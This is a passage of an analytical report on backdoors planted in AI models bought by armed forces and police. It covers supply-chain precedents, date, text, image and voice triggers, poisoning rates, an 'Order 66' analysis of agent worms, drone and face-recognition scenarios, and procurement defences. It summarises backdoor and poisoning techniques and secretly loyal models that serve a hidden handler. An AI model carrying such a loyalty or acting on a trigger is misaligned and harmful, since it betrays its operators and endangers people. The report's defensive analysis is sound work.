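On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah members exploded across Lebanon and parts of Syria. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed at least 37 people, including children, and wounded about 3,000. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

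Israel had gained control of the supply. Two retired agents of Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, told the CBS programme 60 Minutes in December 2024 that the agency began work on the pagers in 2022. It used shell companies to make and sell them under the brand of a Taiwanese firm that did not know who its partner was. The Washington Post reported that Mossad had started getting the walkie-talkies into Lebanon in 2015 and used them to eavesdrop for nine years.

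Hezbollah inspected the pagers by putting them through airport security scanners after they arrived in February 2024, but no alarm went off, according to a Reuters investigation that October. Mossad had hidden a thin sheet of explosive inside each battery. Some users noticed that the batteries drained quickly, but the group was still handing out pagers hours before the attack.

This is the only one of the four cases in which a single signal made equipment across an organisation act at nearly the same moment. Lebanese security sources told Reuters that Hezbollah had ordered 5,000 pagers but that only about 3,000 exploded when the coded message arrived. The others may have been switched off, out of range or not yet issued.

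### Reach, use and secrecy

| | Crypto AG | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | Pagers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | CIA and BND | Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service | Unknown | Israel |
| Access | Owned the supplier | Broke into the supplier | Became co-maintainer | Controlled the supplier |
| Preparation | 16 years to the first fully rigged model | About 14 months | More than two years | About two years |
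| Reach | Over 120 countries, though some got secure machines | Up to 18,000 customers | Mostly pre-release Linux systems | About 5,000 pagers |
| Exploited | Many countries, some for decades | Fewer than 100 customers | None known | About 3,000 pagers |
| Time secret | About 50 years | About nine months | About five weeks | About seven months |
| How it came to light | Leaked official histories | A victim detected an intrusion | A developer noticed slow logins | The explosions |

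The SolarWinds attackers used their backdoor on only 0.6% of the machines they infected, but an attacker on an armed force might use a far larger share. A spy limits his use of a backdoor because he wants to keep it, while someone who wants to disable a force at the start of a war needs it only once and has no reason to hold back. The pagers, about 60% of which went off, are a better comparison for that kind of attack.

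Operations stayed secret far longer when the attacker owned the supplier. Crypto AG's owners could dismiss an engineer who asked too many questions, send an expert to reassure an angry customer, and replace a weakness that had become too obvious. The Russian intruders at SolarWinds could do none of this. The walkie-talkies fit the same pattern, staying secret for nine years until Israel chose to end the secrecy. Still, these are only two operations, and Crypto AG was lucky in its customers. Argentina, for example, suspected its machines after losing the Falklands War in 1982 but kept buying them.

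Inspection had a poor record. Swiss signals experts examined a Crypto machine, SolarWinds' engineers looked into a file that investigators had pointed to, and Hezbollah scanned its pagers, but none of them found the tampering. FireEye, a company that detects intruders, found the SolarWinds backdoor only after noticing a break-in to its own systems. Only the XZ Utils backdoor was found entirely by accident, because it caused a short delay.

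### Programmed and learned backdoors

These precedents are an imperfect guide to AI because three of them involved something that one engineer had designed and another could, in principle, take apart. The XZ backdoor was code, so once Freund was suspicious, he could compare runs with and without it, find where they diverged, and name the file and line where the tampering began. A backdoor in a model's weights has no such line. It may be spread over millions of numbers that the model also uses for legitimate tasks, and nobody can tell its purpose by reading them.

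The Crypto AG machines are the closest match. Their flaw was a mathematical property of the whole design, with no separate malicious part to find, and experts who examined a machine couldn't tell whether the flaw was deliberate. An assessor who finds a trigger-like weakness in a model has much the same difficulty telling a planted backdoor from a natural trojan.

A learned backdoor also lacks the delay that exposed the malicious code in XZ. An image classifier, for example, does the same multiplications whether or not a picture contains the trigger. Unless the model is an agent with internet access, it also can't contact its operators by itself, so it doesn't produce the kind of network traffic that the Justice Department saw. The remaining clues are lower accuracy on some inputs and occasional misfires on inputs that resemble the trigger.

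In other respects the programmer has the advantage. A programmed trigger tests for exact conditions and runs the payload if they hold. Learned triggers vary widely in reliability. SilentCall's worked almost every time, but Hu and colleagues' strongest web-data backdoor worked on only about half of single attempts. Programmed backdoors can fail too. Tan's first version caused crashes on some systems because their memory layout differed from the one the code was written for. But Tan could see the error reports and correct the code in the next release, which someone who poisons another organisation's data usually can't do.

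Software is also easier to verify and repair than a trained model. SolarWinds now builds its products in three separate environments and compares the results, so an intruder would have to tamper with all three. Developers can't simply do the same for models, because two untampered training runs seldom produce identical weights. Malicious code can also be deleted completely, whereas a model treated to remove a backdoor may still respond to the trigger occasionally.

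### Why four cases can't give a rate

Four operations since 1970 might suggest that compromises on this scale are rare. But people can only count the ones that came to light. Suppose that one such operation had begun in each of the past ten years, and that each had a 5% chance of exposure every year. The share still secret today would be

(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰) ÷ 10 ≈ 76%

so there would be about three hidden operations for each known one. The 5% is invented, and the real figure surely differs between a patient spy who owns the supplier and an intruder who must hide from it. If Crypto AG's owners had destroyed their histories, the case might still be a rumour.

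The sample is also biased in the opposite direction. In all four cases the tampered product reached real users or nearly did. Attempts that failed earlier, because a supplier caught the intruder or a buyer chose another product, seldom make the news. If there were many of them, an outsider's chance of success is lower than these cases suggest. Successful inspections seldom make the news either, so inspection may work better than its poor record above suggests.

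The cases are therefore much better evidence of what states will attempt than of how often they succeed. Governments have spent years preparing such operations, and two of them even ran the supplier. An armed force that buys its models from a company whose owners it can't identify is in the same position as Crypto AG's customers, except that models are harder to inspect than cipher machines.

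## Estimating whether one trigger could turn the whole force

An outsider who has put a backdoor into a force's model still can't count on every machine obeying it. The share of the force that one signal affects is roughly

share affected = v × d × r × a

Here v is the share of units that run a tampered version of the model, and d is the share of those that receive the trigger in time. The chance that the backdoor responds is r, and a is the share of responding units that can carry out the payload before a person stops them. Suppose 80% of a fleet runs the tampered version, 60% of those machines receive the signal, the backdoor works nine times in ten, and half the machines can act alone. The attacker then affects

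0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 22%

of the fleet. None of the four numbers is small, but together they spare almost four fifths of the machines. A force that standardises its software, keeps every unit connected and removes human approval pushes v, d and a towards 1.

### What decides how many units a trigger reaches

In 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet. An article in Small Wars Journal points out that the fault lay in one battery's identification system, whereas a similar fault today would recur on every machine running the same AI model. The article is about accidental errors, but planted ones would recur in the same way.

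A force may have fewer models than products, or more. Drones from four companies may all run models derived from the same open-weight model, and a backdoor in that model could have carried over to all four. One product may exist in several versions because units in the field install updates late. A backdoor that arrived with the June update would be absent from machines still running May's version.

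A trigger also has to appear in the model's input. An office assistant's input includes emails, documents, web pages and often the date. A drone's image model receives only pictures, so a date can't trigger it, and neither can a radio message unless other software passes the message on. Each drone's camera covers its own patch of ground, so there may be nothing that every drone in a fleet sees at once. The closest thing to a shared input is the stored satellite imagery that some drones use to navigate. In principle, someone who could alter that imagery might expose every drone that carries it to a trigger.

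Disconnecting a machine keeps out a phrase sent by email but does nothing about a date or a painted mark.

The last factor, a, depends on what the machine is allowed to do without approval. If an officer reviews each recommendation, a backdoor can affect every copy of the model and still cause only many odd suggestions at once, which may reveal the attack.

### One model or four

To take an invented figure, suppose each model a force might buy has a 5% chance of containing an outsider's working backdoor. If the whole force runs one model, the chance of losing the whole force to an outsider is also 5%.

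Now suppose the force divides its units equally among four models, and tampering with one makes tampering with the others no more likely. To lose more than half the force, it must lose at least three models:

4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.05%

The chance that at least one model is compromised rises, however:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

The expected loss is 5% of the force in both cases. Using four models replaces a small chance of losing the whole force with a larger chance of losing part of it. This helps an army that can fight with three quarters of its drones, but it makes things worse if the attacker needs only one compromised unit, for example because every assistant can read the same secret files.

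A shared base model undoes most of the gain. Suppose all four suppliers fine-tune the same downloaded model, and four of the five percentage points of risk come from tampering with that download. If the backdoor survives all four suppliers' training, the chance of losing the whole force is about 4%, more than 80 times the 0.05% above. Even if each supplier's training has an independent one-in-two chance of removing the backdoor, it survives in at least three models 5 times out of 16:

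0.04 × 5/16 ≈ 1.3%

So the risk of losing most of the force is still about 26 times as high as with independent models, although each model is safer than in the original example.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties should be uncorrelated across AI companies, because a single principal is unlikely to compromise every leading developer. The essay names two exceptions. One actor might compromise them all, or one company might pull so far ahead that there is no rival model to check its model against. Its author thinks the second is more likely than not.

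Independence could also fail if several developers collected the same poisoned web pages or used the same labelling contractor. But the arithmetic may overstate the danger from independent models. If different attackers tampered with three of the four, the three backdoors would almost certainly have different triggers, and nobody could set them all off with one signal.

### Triggers by date, text, image and voice

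| Trigger | Reaching the whole force | Accidental firing | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Automatic, if the software tells the model the date | Unlikely, unless a clock is wrong | Anyone who can change the clock |
| Text | A message or document that every assistant reads | More frequent the more people use the system | Anyone who learns the wording |
| Image | Every camera must get a clear view | Depends on how common the object is | Anyone who copies the object |
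| Speaker | Every microphone must pick up the voice | Similar voices, and the target's everyday speech | Probably anyone with a good recording |

**Dates** are the easiest triggers to deliver, and SilentCall's date trigger almost never failed. But the attacker has to choose the date during training, perhaps years ahead, and can't postpone it if the crisis comes late. A tester can expose a simple date trigger by setting the clock forward.

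An attacker can make a backdoor harder to find by requiring two conditions to trigger it. IAPS describes a coding model that inserts flaws only when the codebase appears to be American and a particular company or government name is present. The developer's tests would probably never contain that combination. The extra condition also makes it harder to deliver the trigger to a whole force. If 80% of units meet each condition independently, only 64% meet both.

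A **text** trigger can reach many assistants with little effort, but in a widely used system it has many chances to go off by mistake. Matsuoka cites an experiment, Back-Reveal, in which combinations of two or three ordinary words activated a data-stealing backdoor more than 96% of the time, with false alarms on fewer than 0.3% of inputs. If half a million people each made ten requests a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 15,000 accidental activations daily. To avoid accidental activation for a month, the backdoor would need a false-alarm rate below about one in 150 million, which a test on a few thousand prompts can't establish. A rarer trigger would reduce false alarms, but Hu and colleagues' web-data backdoor worked much less often with a rare string than with a folder name.

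**Images** used as triggers have to work despite distance, angle and bad light. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) reports that a T-shirt with a bear on it hid its wearer from three object-detection models every time in two videos of indoor crowds. The wearer was within 4 metres of the camera and at an angle of no more than 10 degrees. A drone sees its target from much farther away. To fill as much of the picture as a 30-centimetre print at 4 metres, a pattern 400 metres away would have to be 30 metres across. With a lens that magnifies 20 times, it could be 1.5 metres across, which would fit on the roof of a vehicle. The videos don't show whether the T-shirt works at longer range.

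The attacker also needs to poison enough data to make the trigger reliable. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports attack success rates of 90% when half of the training images were poisoned, 85% when 5% were, and 58% when 1% were. The detector's ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so the buyer would not notice the poisoning in any of these cases.

Everyday objects make inconspicuous triggers. *DETOUR* (2026) pasted photographs of a mug, taken from several sides, into training images at many sizes and positions so that the detector would respond to the mug anywhere in the picture. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes software that searches large image collections for other ordinary objects that could serve as triggers. The drawback for the attacker is that other people own mugs and could set off the backdoor by accident.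 *Dangerous Cloaking* used a more specific trigger. When five students wore the same style of shirt in different colours, the detector missed only the student in blue, whichever student that was.

Voices are a new kind of trigger. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models to misbehave whenever a particular person spoke, whatever the person said. They needed only two minutes of real recordings, supplemented with cloned speech. With the actor Judi Dench as the target, the backdoor worked on 90.2% of new clips in one model, Whisper-medium, and was wrongly triggered by 1.7% of other people's clips. For four other actors, the success rate was between 50% and 68%. In one test with voices similar to the target's, the false-alarm rate reached 10.9%.

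Once the model is in service, the attacker doesn't have to deliver anything. If the target is a head of state, one broadcast could reach every machine that transcribes it. But the backdoor goes off whenever the target speaks, so the attacker can't choose the moment. Poor sound also weakens the backdoor. Limiting the audio to telephone quality cut the success rate for Judi Dench's voice from 90.2% to 53.2%, and the result varied widely between training runs. Further training on clean speech nearly eliminated the backdoor in Whisper, though it often survived in a model that combines speech and language.

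Few of these triggers would stay exclusive to the attacker for long, because anyone who learns one can use it, unlike a digital signature. Matsuoka therefore treats a trigger as a reusable security flaw in every copy of the model, one that an insider may leak or another attacker may discover.

### Matsuoka's "Order 66" analysis

Matsuoka's paper, published in August 2026, is the most systematic analysis of how a single order could turn many AI agents at once. He takes the name from Star Wars, in which clone soldiers carry hidden implants and an openly transmitted order makes them kill their commanders. He notes that keeping the implant secret matters much more than keeping the order secret.

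He lists six conditions that every version of the attack must meet:

- a hidden rule is present in the agents (I)
- the rule lasts until the attacker needs it (D)
- something activates it (T)
- the agent has the authority to act (A)
- a valuable target is within that authority (W)
- containment and recovery fail (U)

The rule must also reach enough agents, and he identifies three routes. In one, a shared model or plug-in carries the rule from the start and a later broadcast activates it. In another, clean agents pick up the rule after installation, for instance from a shared memory, and again wait for a broadcast. In the last, compromised agents pass it to one another like a computer worm. Using ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the whole attack is

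I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U ∧ [(release ∧ broadcast) ∨ (seeding ∧ broadcast) ∨ worm]

Reliably blocking any one of the six conditions stops every version of the attack. A defender who can only interfere with the routes has to block more than one. For example, scanning every new model still leaves the seeding and worm routes open.

Worms can spread even when each type of agent seems safe. Matsuoka imagines networked agents that each compromise, on average, 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 more isolated ones before someone removes them. Each compromised isolated agent in turn compromises 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. Within either group the outbreak would die out, because 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. But the two groups keep reinfecting each other, and the outbreak grows if

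0.40 × 0.55 > (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45)

which is true, since 0.22 is more than 0.1375. Each generation is eventually about 9% larger than the one before. The numbers are made up, but a force that tests its networked and isolated systems separately could overlook this kind of feedback.

Matsuoka also grades the evidence for each link. Level A is a controlled experiment, Level B is a weakness in a real, unmodified product, Level C is a confirmed incident, and Level D is a claim without a reproducible observation. Even if every link has been a Level C incident somewhere, the complete chain isn't Level C until somebody observes all of it. He also doesn't multiply success rates from different experiments, because nobody knows whether they would hold in combination. The same warning applies to the formula at the start of this section, which is useful for comparing forces but can't predict a real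 loss.

Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 that completes the chain, and no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. The nearest incidents involved other mechanisms. In July 2025 an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant included an attacker's instruction to delete files and cloud resources, and only a syntax error stopped it from running. The case shows that a trusted update can distribute a destructive order to many agents. In November 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread through 796 software packages, carrying code to destroy the user's files if it could neither steal data nor spread further.

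The damage depends mostly on A and W. Matsuoka compares the same hidden rule in several settings. A model that can only chat produces misleading text. An agent confined to a disposable workspace destroys the workspace. A fleet of connected agents with shared memory, broad credentials and no independent backups could lose everything the agents can reach. AgentWorm, an experiment he cites, supports this. A single malicious message led to lasting infection and further spread in 63% of 2,250 trials, but the full infection never succeeded when the agents ran in isolated environments. None of the 82 public configurations the experimenters could check had that isolation switched on.

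### Sabotage, selective blindness and directed action

An attacker could want a force's machines to fail, to overlook something, or to obey him. Making them obey is much harder than making them fail.

**Secret sabotage** is the easiest because almost any wrong output can make a system useless to its owner, whether a drone crashes or an assistant stops making sense. The backdoor that needed only 250 poisoned documents made the model produce gibberish.

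**Selective blindness** means that the model ignores one person or type of object and otherwise works normally. *TransCAB* (2022) notes that hiding an object from a detector is harder than getting the detector to mislabel it, and that several earlier papers hadn't measured their success on video of real scenes. Face recognition seems easier to blind. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, 2023) describes how to make a system fail on chosen people by changing only its last layer of weights, with no further training. In tests that each targeted one of ten celebrities, the altered system failed to match two pictures of that celebrity 97% to 98% of the time, and remained almost as accurate for everyone else. The method can also make the system treat two particular people as the same person.

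**Directed action** requires the machine to do something specific and useful to the attacker, often over many steps. The best evidence comes from robots that combine a camera with a language model. *AttackVLA* (2025) found that existing attacks couldn't make such robots follow a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker. It then presented a backdoor that could, both in simulation and on physical robots. The trigger was an object in view, such as a popcorn container, together with a particular word in the instruction. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) pursues the same goal with only 1% of the training data poisoned. It explains that controlling a sequence of actions makes it harder to use little poison while keeping control reliable and performance on other tasks normal. *StepTrigger* (2026) studies a less demanding goal in legged robots, where a compromised planner could cause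 a collision by choosing unsafe waypoints.

A little arithmetic shows why duration matters. If a backdoor produces the right movement 99% of the time and the task takes 100 independent steps, it completes the task with a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If a robot has a 95% chance of getting each step right, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 0.6%. Real errors aren't independent, and a robot can sometimes correct a mistake, so this is only a rough estimate. Sabotage doesn't require a long run of correct steps, because one bad step may be enough.

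A capable language model with a secret loyalty might work out for itself the steps needed to serve it. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that such a loyalty is probably harder to plant than an ordinary backdoor, because the model must learn whom it serves and what would help in each new situation. A reader strongly disagreed in a reply, arguing that a model already knows what the Chinese Communist Party is and roughly what it wants, so it might only have to learn that an unexpected mention of bluebells is a message from its handler. This is a good argument that the model could understand the loyalty, but it leaves open whether an outsider could hide the loyalty in the weights, keep it there through later training and rely on it. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists the feasibility of several such attacks among the questions researchers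 still need to test.

### An armed drone fleet

In a hypothetical force, 1,000 attack drones use the same image model. A contractor made the model by fine-tuning a public base model on 20,000 infrared pictures. A pilot sends each drone towards a target, and the drone controls its own final approach. An enemy wants the drones to ignore vehicles with a certain mark on the roof. IAPS also uses the example of a roof mark.

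An outsider could plausibly get in through a dishonest labeller at the contractor. Poisoning web pages would be a poor choice because the pictures that matter are private.

*Teaching the rule* would take 1,000 pictures if 5% of the set must be poisoned. The labeller could add the mark to pictures of vehicles and leave those vehicles unlabelled. Double labelling would expose this.

*Surviving later training* is the enemy's greatest problem once he starts using the mark. After analysts correctly label recordings of marked vehicles, the next training set contradicts the hidden rule. The enemy therefore benefits for less time if the contractor retrains quickly on new recordings.

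*Escaping detection* before then is likely if the contractor checks only accuracy. Weight analysis gave mediocre results on object detectors in the TrojAI programme.

*Delivering the trigger* requires paint but no communication with the drones. Each drone encounters the trigger when it approaches a marked vehicle, so the backdoor can affect the whole fleet, though not all at once.

*Doing damage* depends on how reliably the trigger works and whether a pilot can step in. Suppose the force sends three drones at each tank, every drone would otherwise hit, and each has an independent 90% chance of being fooled. All three then miss 73% of the time. If the chance is 58%, as in the T-shirt researchers' test with 1% poisoning, all three miss about 20% of the time. A pilot who can see the tank may also take over and steer by hand, unless jamming has cut the radio link.

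Selective blindness is therefore a realistic aim against such a fleet, at least for a few weeks. Turning the drones on their own side is much less realistic. The enemy would have to get its mark onto friendly vehicles, or plant a rule that makes the drones search for friendly targets without one. Making all 1,000 crash at noon on a chosen day is no easier through this model, because it does not receive the time as an input. An attacker who wanted that would do better to tamper with the flight software, as attackers have done with pagers and network software.

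### A police force with face recognition and an assistant

A city police force might rent face recognition from a company that serves many other police forces. Its officers might also use a language-model assistant to draft reports and search records.

| Condition | Face recognition | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Brief access to the vendor's weights | Web text, a tampered base model or an insider |
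| Teaching the rule | Feasible with pictures of the chosen person | Easy for simple payloads, harder for useful ones |
| Surviving later training | Lost if the vendor installs a fresh model | Uncertain |
| Escaping detection | Likely, unless a test includes that person | Depends on the vendor's tests |
| Delivering the trigger | The person's own face | A date, or wording in a file that officers open |
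| Doing damage | The system reports no match | Limited to bad drafts unless the assistant can change or send records |

The face-recognition attack is the more worrying. It would hide one spy or criminal from every force that uses the altered model, and it needs neither a signal nor a disguise. Human review hardly helps, because an officer can reject a wrong match but never sees a match that the system failed to report. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a way to search for triggers made of realistic objects without any examples of triggered pictures. Zehavi's method uses no such object, so the search would have nothing to find. Testing the model on photographs of the hidden person would expose the attack, but the police would already have to suspect that person.

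This would still not amount to controlling the force, though a backdoor in the assistant might come closer. If the assistant's software supplies the date, a date trigger would reach every officer's session. A trigger phrase in a circulated bulletin could reach most of them. If the assistant only drafts text, the backdoor would produce thousands of strange or subtly wrong reports for officers to correct. If it can also delete evidence files or email them outside the force, the backdoor could do serious and perhaps permanent harm.

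Transcription is a less obvious risk. Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper to add or remove a "not" when a targeted person spoke, and it did so correctly in 35% of the clips where such a change was possible. In a police interview, one missing word could turn a denial into a confession. The attack could be noticed, though, because it raised the model's word error rate on a standard set of recordings from 3.5% to 6.3%, and a listener could check the transcript against the audio.

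They also trained the speech model, Whisper, to append a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the target's transcripts, then passed the transcripts to ordinary AI agents. Whisper inserted the request in 93% of the target's clips, and 48% to 82% of the altered transcripts led to a transfer, depending on the agent. Overall, roughly 45% to 77% of the target's clips resulted in a transfer. A force that lets an agent act on transcribed speech therefore has to trust the speech model as much as the agent.

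### The case that the danger is realistic

Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne of IAPS make the strongest case. They consider states the most likely attackers because states have money, patience, a military motive and a record of sabotaging nuclear and industrial equipment. They argue that simple backdoors are already technically feasible, and that a drone could work normally in every test and then fail to engage a marked target. In their fictional scenario for 2028, Chinese intelligence poisons a leading coding model so that it writes subtle flaws only into American software. The flawed code ends up in military systems, banks and power networks. The developer discovers the tampering nine months after release, by which time nobody can tell which code is safe.

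In this scenario, the attackers never have to send a signal to a weapon, because the model recognises its surroundings and leaves ordinary software flaws for them to use later. But before planting anything, they must break into the developer and learn how its data filters work.

Forethought, which worries mainly about insiders, gives the example of fully autonomous military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. Harvard's Belfer Center lists the military and law enforcement among the five areas most immediately affected by attacks on AI. No cases are known, but Banerjee argues that the most successful sabotage stays hidden.

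### The case that it is not

The best argument on the other side comes from the research organisation RAND. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from US military AI. It found that many were infeasible to design and deploy, because the attacker would have to know too much about the system and had no practical way to reach it. Conventional ways to hide things were often more practical and more effective. RAND adds that combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further, since a pattern that fools a camera may not fool a radar.

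That work concerned deceptive inputs, not backdoors, and only part of it applies here. An attacker who plants a backdoor doesn't need an existing weakness, but he still has to get the trigger in front of the sensor, and he must also get into the supply chain. RAND's point about conventional methods applies fully, since an enemy who can hide a tank under a net may not bother with a three-year operation against a contractor.

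*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that attacks on AI developed in academic research often ignore operational conditions and may fail in practice, and that a hacker who already has access to the computers can usually do more with an ordinary cyberattack. This argument is persuasive for sabotage but weaker for selective blindness, where the attacker wants the system to keep working and its owner to keep trusting it.

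Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* expects poisoning to become catastrophic only when AI is much more capable than it is today. But it focuses on loyal models that help to seize power, so it offers little reassurance about a detector poisoned to overlook tanks. IAPS concedes that poisoning public web data is a "spray and pray" operation. It also thinks attacks that merely degrade a model are unlikely at present, partly because AI is not yet instrumental to weapons development. That reason is already less convincing for a military that uses AI to help choose hundreds of targets a day.

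The sceptics are most convincing when they doubt that an outsider with no inside access could make thousands of weapons obey one order. That would require an unusually dependable backdoor, a signal that every sensor can receive, and machines that act without approval. IAPS makes its strongest case about a state that gets inside a supplier with a smaller goal, such as a mark that makes drones ignore a target or a face that cameras never match. This second kind of attack can badly hurt a force that is almost immune to the first.

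## Reducing the exposure when buying, updating and deploying models

A force can make a backdoor harder to plant, slower to spread and less useful to whoever planted it. The table lists seven measures in the order a force would take them, from the purchase contract to machines in service.

| Measure | What it protects against | Main cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Downloads, adapters and datasets of unknown origin | Suppliers' time, and fewer willing suppliers | Investigators find a file that no record mentions |
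| Audit of fine-tuning data | Dishonest labellers and altered records | A second set of qualified labellers | The model's errors cluster on one class or mark |
| Signed weights | Changes during storage and delivery | Low, apart from guarding the keys | A validly signed file differs from the supplier's copy |
| Independent tests | Backdoors the supplier missed or hid | Scarce specialists | The model passes, then misbehaves in the force's own software |
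| Staged updates | One bad update reaching every unit at once | Slower improvement, and two versions to support | Units on the old and new versions fail together |
| A trusted earlier version | Long outages after an alarm | Lower accuracy, and upkeep | The old version responds to the trigger too |
| Separate authorisation | Harmful actions by units that respond to a trigger | Slower action, and reliance on radio links | A machine acts and the log shows no approval |

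### Provenance records

A useful provenance record lists the base model, every dataset and adapter used in the product, the firms that labelled the data, and everyone who changed a file. It also gives each file's hash, a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. The buyer should require all this in the contract, because a supplier may not be able to reconstruct it years later. Hershkovitz advises agencies to demand provenance early, while a dataset or model is being made, and not only at deployment.

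A record is mainly useful after someone discovers that a labeller planted bad data, because it shows which models used that labeller's work. It also shows whether two products share a base model, which a buyer can't tell from the brand names. It doesn't stop a labeller from planting bad data.

No experiment has measured how many backdoors such records prevent, and the records can't realistically cover everything. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet public datasets and third-party models. A force could reasonably demand complete records for everything after pretraining and accept a list of sources and hashes for the web data used in pretraining.

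### Auditing the fine-tuning data

A specialised dataset is small enough for people outside the contractor to relabel a random sample. If a dishonest labeller has mislabelled 50 of 20,000 pictures and the force relabels 1,000, the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one of the mislabelled pictures.

One disagreement proves little, because honest labellers make mistakes too. The auditor should check whether the disagreements cluster around one account, one type of vehicle or one visible mark. If they do, the auditor should relabel everything from the accounts that produced them.

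Relabelling misses clean-label attacks, which alter the pictures but leave the labels correct. A force can detect later edits to its own pictures if it records a hash of each one when the sensor takes it. This doesn't work for pictures bought from others, or for a mark that an enemy painted on a vehicle. For text, an AI model can do some of the checking, as one did with partial success in the secret-loyalty experiment.

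### Signing and verifying the weights

To sign a model, the supplier calculates the hash of the weights file and combines it with a secret key:

signature = Sign(secret key, hash of the weights)

Each machine recalculates the hash of the file it receives and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. If an outsider has altered even one weight in transit, the check fails.

A supplier's signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since the supplier signed it. If a labeller planted a backdoor during training, or an intruder edited the weights before the supplier signed the file, the signature will still be valid. SolarWinds signed its tainted Orion updates, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. An attacker who publishes a backdoored model can sign it too.

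A supplier can shorten the unprotected period by having the training system log a hash of the model at the end of each stage. A separate team then signs the final file only if its hash matches the last one logged. If releasing an update also requires two people with separate keys, one stolen password isn't enough. Neither step helps if the training data was tampered with.

### Testing with independent tools

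An attacker can practise evading any scanner he can obtain, and Khilar's experiments showed how well this can work. The force's testers should therefore use some methods and test data that neither the supplier nor the public has seen. They should also test the model inside the force's own software, because some backdoors work only when a particular tool is present.

Reese and colleagues recommend that a certification body or a dedicated AI red team, which plays the attacker, test models before critical use. Staffing either may be difficult. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* argues that licensing a system such as Maven from a company discourages the military from developing its own understanding of the system's risks.

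The people who use the model also need testing. Hershkovitz proposes exercises in which analysts receive plausible but unreliable outputs. These would show whether human review catches such outputs or is only a formality.

### Releasing updates in stages

If a force with 1,000 drones installs an update on 50 of them a month before the rest, an enemy who uses the trigger during that month affects at most 5% of the fleet. But a patient enemy will wait until the rest are updated. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed hidden for about nine months, longer than most forces would delay an update.

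Staging is more likely to catch a backdoor that goes off by accident. If that happens on one mission in 10,000, and the 50 drones each fly two missions a day for 30 days, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.9999^3,000 ≈ 26%

and someone would still have to recognise it as more than an ordinary error. The best evidence for staging is XZ Utils, where the tainted version had mostly reached only pre-release Linux systems when Freund noticed the slow logins.

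A force gets more lasting protection by always keeping some units, say a quarter, one version behind. A backdoor that arrives in an update then can't reach the whole fleet until the next update. But those units stay vulnerable to new camouflage for longer. Delay can even help an attacker who has made drones ignore marked vehicles, because retraining on fresh, correctly labelled recordings would end that attack. Urgent corrections should therefore go through the stages in days, while routine updates can take weeks.

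### Keeping a trusted earlier version

An earlier version of a model helps only if it predates the tampering, and nobody can know in advance when tampering will happen. A force should therefore keep several versions, including one from before each change of base model, dataset or supplier. Storing them costs little, but each must still run on the current hardware. An old version can also be the closely related reference model that the best comparison scanners need.

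Matsuoka warns that an ordinary rollback of a software agent may bring back a rule hidden in its saved memory or plug-ins, or may fail because the agent has damaged the backups. The force therefore has to protect the backups with credentials that no agent holds, and rebuild the agent's memory and plug-ins from sources the force has checked.

### Limiting what a machine can do alone

Separate authorisation works however the backdoor got in, because it restricts the machine's actions and doesn't depend on finding the backdoor. A person can authorise each request, or simple software can check it against fixed rules. A second copy of the same model is a poor choice because the trigger could affect it too.

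In Matsuoka's invented example of a spreading infection, such limits on outside connections and on what agents can store made each generation of compromised agents about 62% smaller than the last, instead of 9% larger.

Limits on individual machines can do little to protect a whole fleet. If 100,000 agents may each delete ten files an hour without approval, together they can delete a million files an hour. A force therefore also needs a fleet-wide limit that pauses the agents when their combined activity is far above normal. But an enemy who learned how to trigger that pause could use it to disable the fleet, so the pause should block only the dangerous type of action.

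A commander can approve an area and a time window before launching a drone, and the drone can obey those limits even if jamming cuts its radio link. The limits reduce the chance that the drone attacks its own side, but they don't help when a drone ignores a marked tank or a face-recognition system fails to report a match, because there is no action to block. Catching those failures requires a second source of information, such as a different kind of sensor or a model from an independent supplier.

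Whatever limits it sets, a force should also monitor its deployed models for unusual behaviour and give someone the authority to stop them.

### One well-examined model or several suppliers

Splitting a force among independent models makes a total loss less likely and a partial loss more likely. It also leaves less of the testing budget for each model. As a hypothetical example, suppose each model has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, and the force replaces any model that fails testing with a clean one. Testing might catch 80% of backdoors if the whole budget went to one model, but only 40% if the budget were divided among four.

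| | One model | Four independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a backdoor gets through in a given model | 1% | 3% |
| Expected share of the force affected | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that more than half the force is affected | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance that any of the force is affected | 1% | 11.5% |

Using several suppliers is the better choice for attack drones if the force can absorb a partial loss, while one well-examined model is safer for office assistants that share secret files. An attacker may have practised evading the scanners, which would make the extra testing of a single model less valuable and strengthen the case for several suppliers.

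Several suppliers help only if their models are really independent, and the provenance records are the way to check.

### A domestic model or an open-weight one

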